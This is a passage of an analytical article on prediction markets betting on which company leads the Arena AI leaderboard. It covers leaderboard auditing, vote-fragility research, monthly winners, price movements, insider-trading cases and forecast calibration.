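In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and users noticed that the version on Arena differed from the one they could download. Meta had tuned the Arena version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, to appeal to voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the public version to the site and tightened its policies.

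The episode also drew attention to Arena's practice of letting companies test models anonymously before release. Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions at once and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4.

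Choosing the highest of many scores creates an upward bias even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with an interval of ±10 points. By luck alone, the highest score will on average be about 10 points above the versions' true strength. Publishing only that score gives the company an apparent lead that is due to luck. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from testing is genuine, and the part due to luck should shrink as the public votes on the released model.

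Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how much data companies received. Google received about 19.2% of the data and OpenAI about 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. On some days, up to 34% of battles involved a model from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the maximum for smaller developers such as the Allen Institute for AI.

The extra data can help a company train models that suit Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that training on Arena data can raise a model's win rate on Arena-style questions. It doesn't show how many points any company gained on the live ranking, because ArenaHard is a separate test and the experiment used one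 controlled setting.

Their last complaint was that Arena removed models without notice. It had officially retired 47 of the 243 public models, but by their count it had stopped showing 205 to users without announcing it. Most of these were open models. Bradley–Terry links models through their shared opponents, so removing many models can make the remaining scores less reliable.

Most of the team worked at or with Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that Cohere's model seemed to appear less often than others. They therefore have an interest in the result, though much of their evidence is counts that don't depend on their opinion of the site. They asked Arena to publish every score, limit private versions to about three at a time, choose models for battles more evenly and apply the same removal rules to everyone.

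Arena disputed the findings, The Decoder reported. It has defended showing some models more often than others as a way to give users time with the most relevant systems they have asked for. That is a reasonable aim for a website, but it conflicts with comparing models evenly, which would make the ranking most accurate.

In September 2025 Arena began to mark some scores as "preliminary". The label applies to models that companies tested anonymously before release, and it stays until enough new votes arrive. This partly accounts for luck in a debut score, but it doesn't show how many other versions the company tried.

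Private testing also does little to explain which companies have led since. Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. Anthropic isn't among them, yet it won several of the monthly markets in 2026.

### How few votes can change the leader

A small lead can depend on few votes. In the November table, Carbon was 4 points ahead of Argon, which is equivalent to about 0.6 percentage points in Carbon's share of wins. Ignoring Arena's weights, the two would have been level if about 25 of Carbon's 4,273 votes had gone to the opposing models instead.

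Huang, Shen and colleagues tested this kind of fragility on real Arena data in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model. They searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, so randomly removing the same number would rarely have that effect. Still, the result shows that first place can depend on a few votes when the leaders are close.

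Voting to manipulate the ranking is a more serious concern, particularly when people have money on the outcome. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated Arena offline and found that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defences. They worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures, so the figure is not an estimate of how many votes it would take today.

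Arena's filter for unusual voting patterns should make such attempts harder. But the confidence intervals account only for chance, not for manipulation. A coordinated group could add votes that both raise a model's score and narrow its interval.

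## Which companies have won, and how often the winner changed

Either Google or Anthropic has won every monthly market since August 2025. Google won the first six, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October 2026. The table shows the results and trading volumes that DeFi Rate collected from the two platforms, with a row added for November 2026.

| Month | Polymarket company | Kalshi model | Polymarket volume | Kalshi volume |
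|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | gemini-2.5-pro | $7.50m | $291,000 |
| September 2025 | Google | gemini-2.5-pro | $2.92m | $92,000 |
| October 2025 | Google | gemini-2.5-pro | $4.66m | $279,000 |
| November 2025 | Google | gemini-3-pro | $7.48m | $810,000 |
| December 2025 | Google | gemini-3-pro | $36.33m | $471,000 |
| January 2026 | Google | gemini-3-pro | $28.97m | $1,542,000 |
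| February 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6 | $22.46m | $3,230,000 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $16.22m | $559,000 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $21.09m | $1,411,000 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $11.88m | $905,000 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-4-6-thinking | $22.32m | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model | $8.23m | $1,689,000 |
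| August 2026 | Anthropic | claude-opus-5-max | $3.27m | $155,000 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | No listed model | $4.24m | $254,000 |
| October 2026 | Google | No listed model | $4.24m | $97,000 |
| November 2026 | Google (almost certain) | – | – | – |

DeFi Rate also promotes sign-up offers for both platforms, so it has a reason to make the markets look busy but no obvious reason to misreport who won. Other sources agree with it where they overlap. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* shows that Polymarket paid out on Google in November 2025, with the same $7.5 million of volume.

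Accrue's figures also come from Polymarket, so they can't be used to check whether the payouts matched the leaderboard. Weekly reports of Arena's ranking are a better check. IT之家 reported Anthropic in first place in the weeks of 6 July and 31 August 2026, and *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026) lists Google first in the week of 12 October. All three rankings are consistent with the table, though they use Arena's default setting, with style control on.

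The November 2026 result is inferred from the leaderboard just before the check. On 24 November, DeFi Rate listed three Google models at the top, with Carbon at 1,539 points, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. They still held the top three places in the ranking for the week to 29 November.

A new rival was the main remaining risk. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Arena's changelog, lists no new text models between 23 and 30 November. This is weak evidence because the copy also omits Neon's debut in the text ranking, which IT之家 reported that week.

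### The end of 2025

Google won Polymarket's year-end 2025 market on the best AI model. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* shows Google at 99.9% shortly before the payout. Google also won Polymarket's market on the second-best model at the end of December, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December*.

PolymarketScan puts the year-end market's volume at $31.1 million, while DeFi Rate gives $36.3 million for December. The two figures probably describe the same market at different times. PolymarketScan recorded its figure while all nine contracts were still open, so the figure excludes any later trading. It may also leave out some of the smaller outcomes.

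Neither total is a good measure of how much money people bet on the likely winners. The busiest contract in PolymarketScan's list was on Microsoft, at $8.7 million, although Microsoft had a 0.1% chance of winning. Google's contract had $4.2 million, or 14% of the total. In November 2025 the busiest contract was on Mistral, a French developer, and in January 2026 it was on the Chinese company Meituan.

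Sources differ far more on single contracts like these. Accrue gives the Meituan contract a volume of $7.5 million, while Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model at the end of January* gives $258,000, about 29 times less. A likely reason is that Accrue counts every share at its $1 face value, while Struct counts the money that changed hands.

That choice makes a large difference for a long shot. Struct's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31* shows that in January 2025 one trader bought about 2,910 Yes shares at 0.1 cents each, for $2.91, and another paid about $2,907 for the same number of No shares. The volume of this trade is $2,910 at face value, but only $2.91 if a site counts what the Yes buyer paid. It is therefore safest to compare volumes within one source, and even then much of a busy month's total may come from trades on companies with almost no chance.

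### Before August 2025

The earlier record has gaps, but it adds xAI to the winners in the table. Polymarket's February 2025 market paid out on xAI, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have the top AI model on February 28?*.

Google led before that. On 3 January 2025, Mousterou (2025) recorded Gemini at 83% and ChatGPT at 13% to be first at the end of the month. Gemini seems to have stayed first. The play-money market *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position* resolved to 1 February 2025, and its rules required a Google model to have been first for the whole preceding month. A lead by another developer in December would have ruled out that date, so the result implies that Google also led at the end of 2024.

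By June 2025 Google was first again. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) reproduces Arena's table from 12 June, in which Google's two best models were first and second with 1,478 and 1,446 points. OpenAI's best model was third with 1,425. The 53-point gap between the two companies was much larger than the margins of error, which were at most 7 points.

In 2024 the lead was less clear-cut, as the March tie between OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

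### The rate of change

The fifteen confirmed monthly results since August 2025 include fourteen month-to-month transitions. The winner changed in two of them, from January to February 2026 and from September to October 2026, so the estimated chance of a change in any one month is one in seven. Someone who always bet on the previous month's winner would have been right twelve times out of fourteen.

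Two changes are very little to estimate a rate from. Suppose the chance of a change is the same every month, p, and that each month is independent of the others. The standard exact 95% interval leaves out any value of p that would make the actual record too surprising. At its lower end, two or more changes in fourteen steps would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − p)^14 − 14p(1 − p)^13 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.8%

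At its upper end, two or fewer changes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^14 + 14p(1 − p)^13 + 91p²(1 − p)^12 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 42.8%

The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 43% a month. At 43%, the lead would change almost every other month, while at 2%, most years would have no change.

Including the months before August 2025 gives a slightly higher rate. The lead passed from Google to xAI in February 2025 and was back with Google by June. From January 2025 to October 2026, there were at least four changes in 21 month-to-month steps, or 19%, with an interval of about 5% to 42%. Four is a minimum because the lead could have changed more than once between February and August 2025. Adding November 2026 to the fifteen results as a Google win makes little difference, giving two changes in fifteen steps, or 13%.

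There is strong evidence that last month's winner helps to predict this month's, although the interval leaves the strength of the effect uncertain. Google won seven of the fifteen months and Anthropic won eight. If those wins had come in random order, the winner would have changed between seven and eight times on average. Only 15 of the 6,435 possible orders have two changes or fewer, a chance of about 0.2%.

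A constant monthly rate is still a simplification, because the lead tends to change when a strong new model arrives. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 to the text ranking on 6 February 2026, and Anthropic won that month for the first time in the table. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and Google won October.

But most major releases don't change the winner. During Anthropic's eight-month run, Arena added these models from its main rivals, among others:

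| Added to the text ranking | Model | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI |
| 9 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta |
| 27 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| 31 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | xAI |
| 11 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |

OpenAI hasn't won once in the fifteen months. It released several generations of GPT models in that time, but none of them was first at the end of a month.

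### Leads within a month

A company can take first place after one monthly check and lose it before the next, and the table won't show it. This probably happened in November 2025. Arena added xAI's Grok 4.1 to the text ranking on 17 November and Google's Gemini 3 Pro the next day. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists a score of 1,483 for the stronger version of Grok 4.1, which xAI reported. That was probably enough to overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro, the winner in October. If so, xAI led for about a day, but the monthly results show an unbroken Google run.

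A single episode like this adds two lead changes, one when the challenger takes first place and another when it loses it. Counting Grok's day in first place would raise the total for the fifteen months from two lead changes to four. The one-in-seven figure is therefore the chance that two successive month-end winners differ, and the lead may actually change more often.

The timing of a check can also determine which company wins a month. Argon joined the text ranking on 30 September 2026, the day of the September check, but Anthropic still won. Arena's changelog doesn't give the hour, so Argon may have arrived after Polymarket's check at noon, or it may not yet have been ahead on the table that decides the contracts. If it had been first by noon, Google would have won September and Anthropic's run would have been seven months instead of eight, but the number of lead changes would have been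 the same.

Arena has released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, which can be used to check for short leads directly. Each entry has a publication date, and the text rankings come both with and without style control. The text rankings go back to May 2023, and since then the average score of the top five models has risen from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500.

A researcher could count every recorded lead change by taking the full text history without style control, keeping only the overall category, and checking whether the company with the highest-scoring model changed from one publication date to the next. This count would still miss any lead that began and ended between two publications.

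The data also need some checking. On the dataset's discussion page, andreferretti pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the site's top ten but missing from the style-controlled data (*Text style control is out of sync*). A maintainer updated the file by hand. The contracts depend on the version of the text data without style control, but a similar gap there could hide a short lead.

The available weekly rankings for 2026 show no hidden leads. The July, August–September and October reports each describe the leader as keeping first place from the previous week, so together they cover six weeks. Google was first in all three rankings from November 9 to 29. Most weeks of the year remain unchecked, including all those from February to June.

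### Changes of model within one company

The winning model changed at least five times in the fifteen months, and only two of those changes were also changes of company. Company contracts don't record a switch between two models from the same company. Google's six-month run began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended with Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's run began with Claude Opus 4.6, passed to the "thinking" version of the same model in March, and had reached Claude Opus 5 by August.

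Kalshi's table doesn't identify the winning model in July, September or October, so the true number of model changes is probably six or seven. The dates in Arena's changelog suggest the winners were Claude Opus 5, added on 27 July, and Claude Opus 5.5, added on 25 September. Each was added less than a week before the monthly check, too late for Kalshi to have listed it when that month's market opened.

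The leading model can also depend on the style control setting. On 31 August, Kalshi paid out on claude-opus-5-max, using the table without style control. In the default table for the week that began that day, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 points, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,505 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 1,504. Anthropic made both leading models.

As with Google in November, Anthropic's lead over other companies in July was firmer than its top model's lead over the next model. In the week of 6 July, Anthropic held the first five places, with scores of 1,505, 1,504, 1,503, 1,498 and 1,494. Meta was next with 1,490, so any one of the five models would have kept Anthropic first. The top model led the second by one point, well within the margin of error, but led Meta's by 15.

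Google's lead in the middle of October was larger, but without its Argon model, Anthropic would have been back in front. Argon had 1,525 points, 18 more than Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic held the next three places. By 22 November Google would have led even without Argon and Carbon, because its Neon model had 1,513 points and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,511.

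## What moves the prices, and who trades

In both year-end markets so far, traders abandoned their initial favourite. The new favourite was usually a company that had recently taken first place on Arena, so prices moved after the leaderboard changed more often than before.

### The 2025 market

On Kalshi, the favourite for 2025 changed from ChatGPT to Grok to Gemini. Grok led for two weeks in March, just after xAI had won Polymarket's February market. It lost the lead after xAI added a research feature and an image editor, according to Kubinec. For the rest of the year, Grok's price moved almost in step with ChatGPT's. This would make sense if traders had come to see the market as a bet for or against Google, since good news for Gemini lowers both rivals' chances.

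Powerdrill's *Best AI at the End of 2025?* (2025) puts Gemini at roughly 40% in August and above 75% by December. It attributes the rise to Gemini 3 Pro's votes on Arena, but those can't explain most of it, because Arena only added the model on 18 November. Gemini was already at 58% on Kalshi in late August, after Google had won that month even though OpenAI released GPT-5. Gemini 3 then pushed the price above 91%, with about six weeks left.

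A release can also raise a price temporarily. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, traders put the chance that a Chinese model would reach first place at more than 40%, but by late December that had fallen to about 2%.

### The 2026 market

The prices below are for the year-end 2026 company market and come, in order, from listings by Solflare, Octagon AI, PredictMarketCap (a site that collects prices from both platforms), Solflare again, Prediction Hunt, Polymarket Explorer, Orrery and Humphries. Most dates are approximate, and a dash marks a company without a quoted price.

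| Date in 2026 | Platform | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Kalshi | 51% | – | – | 24% |
| 7 February | Kalshi | 48% | – | 14% | – |
| 24 March | Kalshi | 26% | 48% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 April | Kalshi | 26% | 51% | 15% | – |
| 13 May | Kalshi | 19% | 59% | 18% | 7% |
| 14 June | Polymarket | 15% | 67% | 11% | 3% |
| 29 July | Polymarket | 12% | – | 9% | 3% |
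| 27 September | Polymarket | – | 75% | 9% | – |

Anthropic overtook Google between early February and late March, while it was winning its first two monthly markets. The later rise from 59% to 67% may partly reflect the change of platform. Even prices from the same platform can be hard to compare. An undated Octagon AI listing, saved around 3 April, shows Claude at 41% on Kalshi, 10 points below Solflare's figure.

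Google probably regained the lead in the year-end market in October. Argon's release made Google the favourite to win that month, and by 24 November Google's Carbon model was the favourite in Kalshi's named-model market for December, according to DeFi Rate. Kalshi settles that market at the same minute as its year-end company contract, so traders who favoured Carbon in one would have had little reason to favour Anthropic in the other.

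OpenAI started 2025 as the favourite, but in 2026 it never rose above 20% in any of these listings.

Prices on PredictMarketCap's page from late March also suggest that traders expected Anthropic's advantage to shrink a lot by June and hardly at all in the six months after that. Anthropic was at 97% for the end of March, 57% for June and 48% for December. However, the listed June prices added up to 116%, and dividing by that total lowers Anthropic's June figure to 49%. The same rough correction leaves December at 48%.

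### How news changes a price

Most news about a coming model affects either the chance that it will arrive before the check or the chance that it will be first if it does. A company's chance of winning combines the two:

P(first) = P(new model in time) × P(first with it) + P(no new model in time) × P(first without it)

Suppose a company has a 60% chance of getting a new model onto Arena before 31 December. It would have a 50% chance of first place with the model and a 5% chance without it. Its contract is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 cents. If a delay cuts the chance of arriving in time to 20%, the value falls to 14 cents, even though the model is just as good.

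Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The next day, Anthropic's price in Kalshi's by-date market, on which companies would have a top-ranked model during 2026, rose from 43% to 85%, according to Octagon AI. Google remained the favourite in the year-end market, at about 48%. Both prices were reasonable, because a company could win the by-date contract by leading at a single daily check.

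The release of Muse Wonder in October had a much smaller effect, raising Meta's price for that month from about 1.5% to 3.5%, as 吳 reported. The model was strong but unlikely to win the month. Its first Arena score was 1,513, according to 杨, while Google's Argon had started with 1,525.

A model can win before the public can use it. IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Google at first gave Argon only to selected cyber defenders and partners. Carbon also went to selected users first, on 28 October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and it led Arena's text ranking a day later. A trader who waited for a general launch before buying Google would have been late both times.

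For these contracts, a model's first Arena score matters more than its launch because it replaces a guess about how voters will like the model with an estimate. AutoEval can provide a provisional score within an hour. Argon's first score was 16 points above that of Claude Opus 5.5, the previous leader. Two weeks later, traders still gave other companies a combined 30% chance, since a rival had until the end of October to release something better.

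Some traders may get a hint even earlier. Companies can test models anonymously on Arena before release, so a user may notice an unfamiliar model giving unusually good answers and guess who made it. A correct guess suggests that a release is near and that voters will like the model. But the guess could easily be wrong, and a company may test many versions that it never releases.

Delays have the opposite effect. In August 2026, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* reported that Google had delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because the model was struggling to meet internal performance targets. Google's year-end price had already fallen from 19% in May to 12% in late July. The delay may have contributed, but Anthropic was also winning every month.

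### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to suspend it three days later because of US export controls. Traders still favored Anthropic after the suspension. Its price to win the month was 90% on about 15 June, according to Struct, and 96% by about 19 June. Its year-end price on Polymarket was 67% two days after the suspension.

Anthropic didn't need Fable 5 to win Kalshi's June market, which paid out on the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6. That model had also won the previous three months. Losing a new model lowers a company's price only if the company needs that model to rank first.

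Traders could bet on the suspension itself in separate markets. Around 19 June, Polymarket traders gave Fable 5 a 23% chance of returning for US customers by 22 June, 58% by 26 June and 71% by 1 July. Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with new safety classifiers, which screen requests. The 1 July contract had $317,000 of volume, far more than the year-end company market had at the time.

### Hobbyists, professionals and bots

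Many of the bets are tiny. In mid-June, one trader paid 24 cents for 20 Yes shares on Amazon having the best model at the end of 2026. The largest recent trade in Struct's listing was about $83. Trades of this size fit Kubinec's description of the platforms as heavily advertised to ordinary people.

A market like this gives serious traders little reason to correct a price. Amazon's No shares cost 98.8 cents, so someone certain that Amazon would lose could earn 1.2% by waiting more than six months. That is about 2.2% a year before any fees or interest, and the money is tied up unless the trader sells early. Amazon's price of 1.2% may therefore mean only that nobody wanted to make that trade.

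Full-time traders have been entering prediction markets in general. Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* describes Susquehanna, a large trading firm, as Kalshi's first official market maker, which means it offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. The trading firm DRW was building a prediction-market desk with base salaries of $175,000 to $200,000. Even the lower figure is about 15 times the $11,618 traded in Polymarket's year-end AI market by mid-June, so these firms may not watch this market.

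Some automated traders are bots that copy other accounts. Polymarket's trades are public, so a bot can find an account with a good record and buy whatever it buys. One bot reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000 by following suspected insiders who bet on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Copying could move the price in an AI market far more than the original bet would, even if the copied account had only been lucky.

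### Why high volume can mean little

Two long shots attracted heavy trading in Polymarket's year-end 2025 market. Microsoft and Tencent were both priced at 0.1% near the end, yet Microsoft had $8.7 million of volume and Tencent had $4.1 million, almost as much as Google, the eventual winner. Google's main rivals attracted less, with $2.8 million for OpenAI, $2.6 million for Anthropic and $2.5 million for xAI, according to PolymarketScan.

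If people had been trading on information, most of the money should have been on companies with a real chance. More likely, traders bought No on hopeless companies because it offered a small, nearly certain return over a few days. Counting shares at face value may also have inflated the Microsoft figure, which isn't evidence that anyone had researched the company's prospects.

Liquidity, the money available in standing offers, is more useful for judging how easily a price will move. PolymarketScan recorded about $2 million in liquidity across the nine contracts shortly before the 2025 payout. Even this total can mislead if most of the offers are on long shots.

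Trading is usually concentrated in markets that are about to close. In mid-June 2026, Struct put the volume of Polymarket's contract on Anthropic to win that month at $2.03 million, roughly 175 times the total for all companies in the platform's year-end market. In the year-end market, Anthropic's contract had a volume of $1,530, and Google's had less ($726) than Microsoft's ($805) or ByteDance's ($793). Google's quoted 15% chance was therefore based on very little trading.

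Kalshi's year-end market was busier than Polymarket's. By late January 2026 it had $509,000 of volume, compared with $1.12 million for the named-model market that closed that month. Its prices should be somewhat harder to move, though traders had eleven months of possible releases to consider.

### Bets that looked like inside information

Employees of AI companies know things, especially release dates, that could make them money in these markets. In the example of the contract worth 32 cents, an employee who knew the new model would be on Arena in time would value the contract at 50 cents, while one who knew it would be late would value it at 5 cents.

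Suspicion of insider trading grew in December 2025, when a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, as The Information reported. Kubinec doubted that anyone with access to OpenAI would risk a job there for a few thousand dollars. Bets on the release had reached nearly $10 million in a week, so some accounts were bound to do well even without inside information.

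Dubach reports a broader search for such accounts. An AI system built by Compound AI examined Polymarket's records and found several that were "oddly good" at predicting OpenAI's launch dates, including at least one that traded only on OpenAI. These accounts deserve investigation, but anyone who searches through thousands of accounts will always find some with excellent records. Polysights, a tool that flags suspicious trades, reports that about 85% of the trades it flagged won. That win rate is hard to interpret without the prices paid, because someone who always buys at 85 cents should win 85% of the time with no private information.

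In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The case concerned bets on which people would top Google's list of the year's searches, not bets on AI models. Prosecutors allege that he had seen the company's confidential data and made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket under the alias "AlphaRaccoon" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed a civil complaint the same day (Sidley, *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited*, 2026).

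One alleged bet put $937,688 on Bianca Censori, Kanye West's wife, not being the most searched person, Fortune (2026) reported. Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and Google put him on leave, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Google Employee Charged in Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (2026). His was the second known federal criminal case over prediction-market trades, according to Allyn (2026), in *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*. The earlier defendant was an American soldier who bet on Maduro's capture.

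The case may have a link to AI. Before the charges, Dubach reported that the same account had made over $150,000 by correctly predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0. The charges are based on the search bets, and wrongdoing in the Gemini trades is only suspected. Those trades were also bets on a launch date, not on who would lead Arena.

### The rules on insiders

Trading on private information is not always illegal in these markets. Under the federal commodities rule, prosecutors have to show that the trader breached an existing duty, such as an employee's duty of confidentiality. A Google engineer who bets on a secret launch date has probably breached such a duty, but an Arena user who recognises an anonymous model and trades on that has not. According to Dubach, someone who overhears bankers discussing a deal in a restaurant generally hasn't either.

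Kalshi's own ban seems to go further. Solflare's copy of the terms for Kalshi's year-end AI contract excludes anyone who works for the source of the ranking or has non-public information. Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, and Dubach wrote in early 2026 that it had completed more than 200 investigations in a year. In August, Fortune reported a further crackdown. At the start of the year, Polymarket's international site still let people trade from anonymous crypto wallets, which make a ban hard to enforce, and its terms didn't specifically mention insider trading.

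Many companies already forbid staff to trade shares on confidential information, and The Information found that more of them were extending those policies to prediction markets. The law firm Debevoise recommends this in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), which describes the Google case as the first against an employee of a public company.

### Do insiders help or harm the market?

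Some supporters of prediction markets want insiders to trade because it makes prices more informative. If an employee who knows that a model is about to launch buys at 32 cents, the price moves towards 50 and everyone else gets a better forecast. On this view, keeping insiders out defeats the purpose of having a market.

The objection is that other traders lose the money that insiders win. Dubach compares the problem to the used-car market in George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad offer less, and sellers of good cars leave. In a prediction market, ordinary traders leave once they realise they are trading against insiders. The economist Eric Zitzewitz says these markets "require loads of uninformed investors to function".

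Insiders widen the gap between the prices at which other traders can buy and sell. Suppose an event is 50% likely, a fraction q of orders come from insiders who know the outcome, and everyone else buys or sells at random. Insiders buy only if the event will happen and sell only if it won't, so its probability is (1 + q)/2 after a buy order and (1 − q)/2 after a sell order. To avoid losing money, a market maker must charge at least (1 + q)/2 and pay at most (1 − q)/2, so the gap is at least q.

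If 10% of orders come from insiders, the market maker has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45. An ordinary trader then loses 5 cents a contract on average. As ordinary traders leave, insiders make up a larger share, the gap between the buying and selling prices widens, and more people leave. The price might be very accurate just after an insider trades, but eventually there may be too few people to trade with.

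Insiders probably have a smaller advantage in the leaderboard markets than in the search case. According to prosecutors, Spagnuolo had access to the data that decided the result. A Google employee who knows Gemini's launch date still has to guess what Anthropic and OpenAI will release and how Arena's users will vote. Such an employee could profit on average while losing many individual bets.

Some companies use what their employees know without letting them take money from outsiders. Google and Anthropic both run internal prediction markets where staff bet fake money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. Outsiders don't see the prices, so these markets don't improve public forecasts.

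Trading on the monthly AI markets fell during 2026 and was lower still in November, with about $1.95 million across both platforms by the 24th. Insiders may not be the cause, because Polymarket's volume was still high in June, the month after prosecutors announced the charges, and fell sharply only in July. By then Anthropic had won five months in a row, and traders may have found the question less interesting.

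## How well the prices have matched the results

A single result can't show whether a 70% forecast was good. If a market gives Google a 70% chance of winning and Google loses, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been sound and the less likely outcome happened. Judging the prices requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration means that events happen as often as their prices imply:

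P(event happens | price = p) = p, for every price p

The usual way to check whether prices are calibrated is to group contracts by price and count how many in each group paid out. Prices near 60 cents are calibrated if about 60 of every 100 contracts in that range pay out. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used groups of 0–5%, 5–15% and so on up to 95–100%.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. The company that wins one month has won the next about 86% of the time, so someone who gave every leader 86% would be well calibrated without ever seeing a change coming. The Brier score also takes account of how bold the forecasts are:

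Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast, yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and N is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.17 for a 79% favourite.

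For a market with many companies, one can add the squared errors of all the contracts, which gives a total between 0 and 2.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would fix its rules before anyone looked at the results. It would take every company's price one day, one week, one month, three months and a year before each check, and score those prices against the outcome. It would then score a simple rival forecast, that today's leader will still be first. The market's skill is

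Skill = 1 − (Brier score of prices ÷ Brier score of the simple forecast)

which is positive only if the prices did better.

How hard the simple forecast is to beat depends on how far ahead it looks. Among the fifteen monthly winners from August 2025 to October 2026, the same company was first again this often:

| Months ahead | Pairs of months | Same company first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12 (86%) |
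| 3 | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| 6 | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| 12 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The simple forecast has probably been right every time when made a week ahead. Both new winners took first place more than three weeks before the check, so traders can hardly improve on that forecast in the last few days. Prices could be more useful one to six months ahead, when the leader often changes but the timing is hard to guess.

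A forecast that gave the leader 100% every month would have scored 0.143 over the fourteen steps. One that gave it 86% would have scored 0.122, but nobody knew in advance to use 86%.

Some of the prices needed for such a test don't exist. Polymarket opened its March 2026 market on 2 December 2025, almost four months ahead, but on 24 November 2026 DeFi Rate reported that Polymarket had not yet listed one for December. Only the year-end contracts trade a year ahead, and so far only the 2025 ones have paid out. General studies also lack prices. The LessWrong post covered 7,661 markets, but only about 2,000 had enough price history to compare different horizons.

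### The failed forecasts for March and June 2026

On 12 January 2026, eleven weeks before the check, *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* had Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. DeepSeek was at about 3%, Alibaba at about 1%, and five other companies were below 1%. Anthropic won, so the total squared error was

0.79² + 0.103² + 0.055² + (0.036 − 1)² + 0.03² + 0.01² ≈ 1.57

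The five smallest companies add almost nothing to the score. Giving each of the eleven companies an equal chance, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.91, much better than the traders did. The traders still did better than the leader-stays forecast, which gave Google a 100% chance and scored 2, the worst possible score.

Anthropic's victory was much more surprising than Google's defeat, since these prices gave Anthropic a 3.6% chance of winning, or about one in 28, and Google, the favourite at 79%, about a one-in-five chance of losing. Claude Opus 4.6 joined Arena's ranking 25 days after the date of these prices. PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026) had Anthropic at 97% by 24 March.

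Traders had made much the same mistake in late December, when they favored Google in two markets that Anthropic went on to win. Kubinec reported at the time that Polymarket's odds of Google being first were 74% for the end of March and 65% for the end of June.

The three failed bets are weaker evidence against the prices than three independent failures would be, because Anthropic taking the lead in February and keeping it was enough to make all three fail. If the prices were calibrated and the bets independent, the chance of all three failing would be about 2% (0.26 × 0.35 × 0.21). If the other two bets always failed when the January one did, it would be 21%.

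### Scoring the available prices

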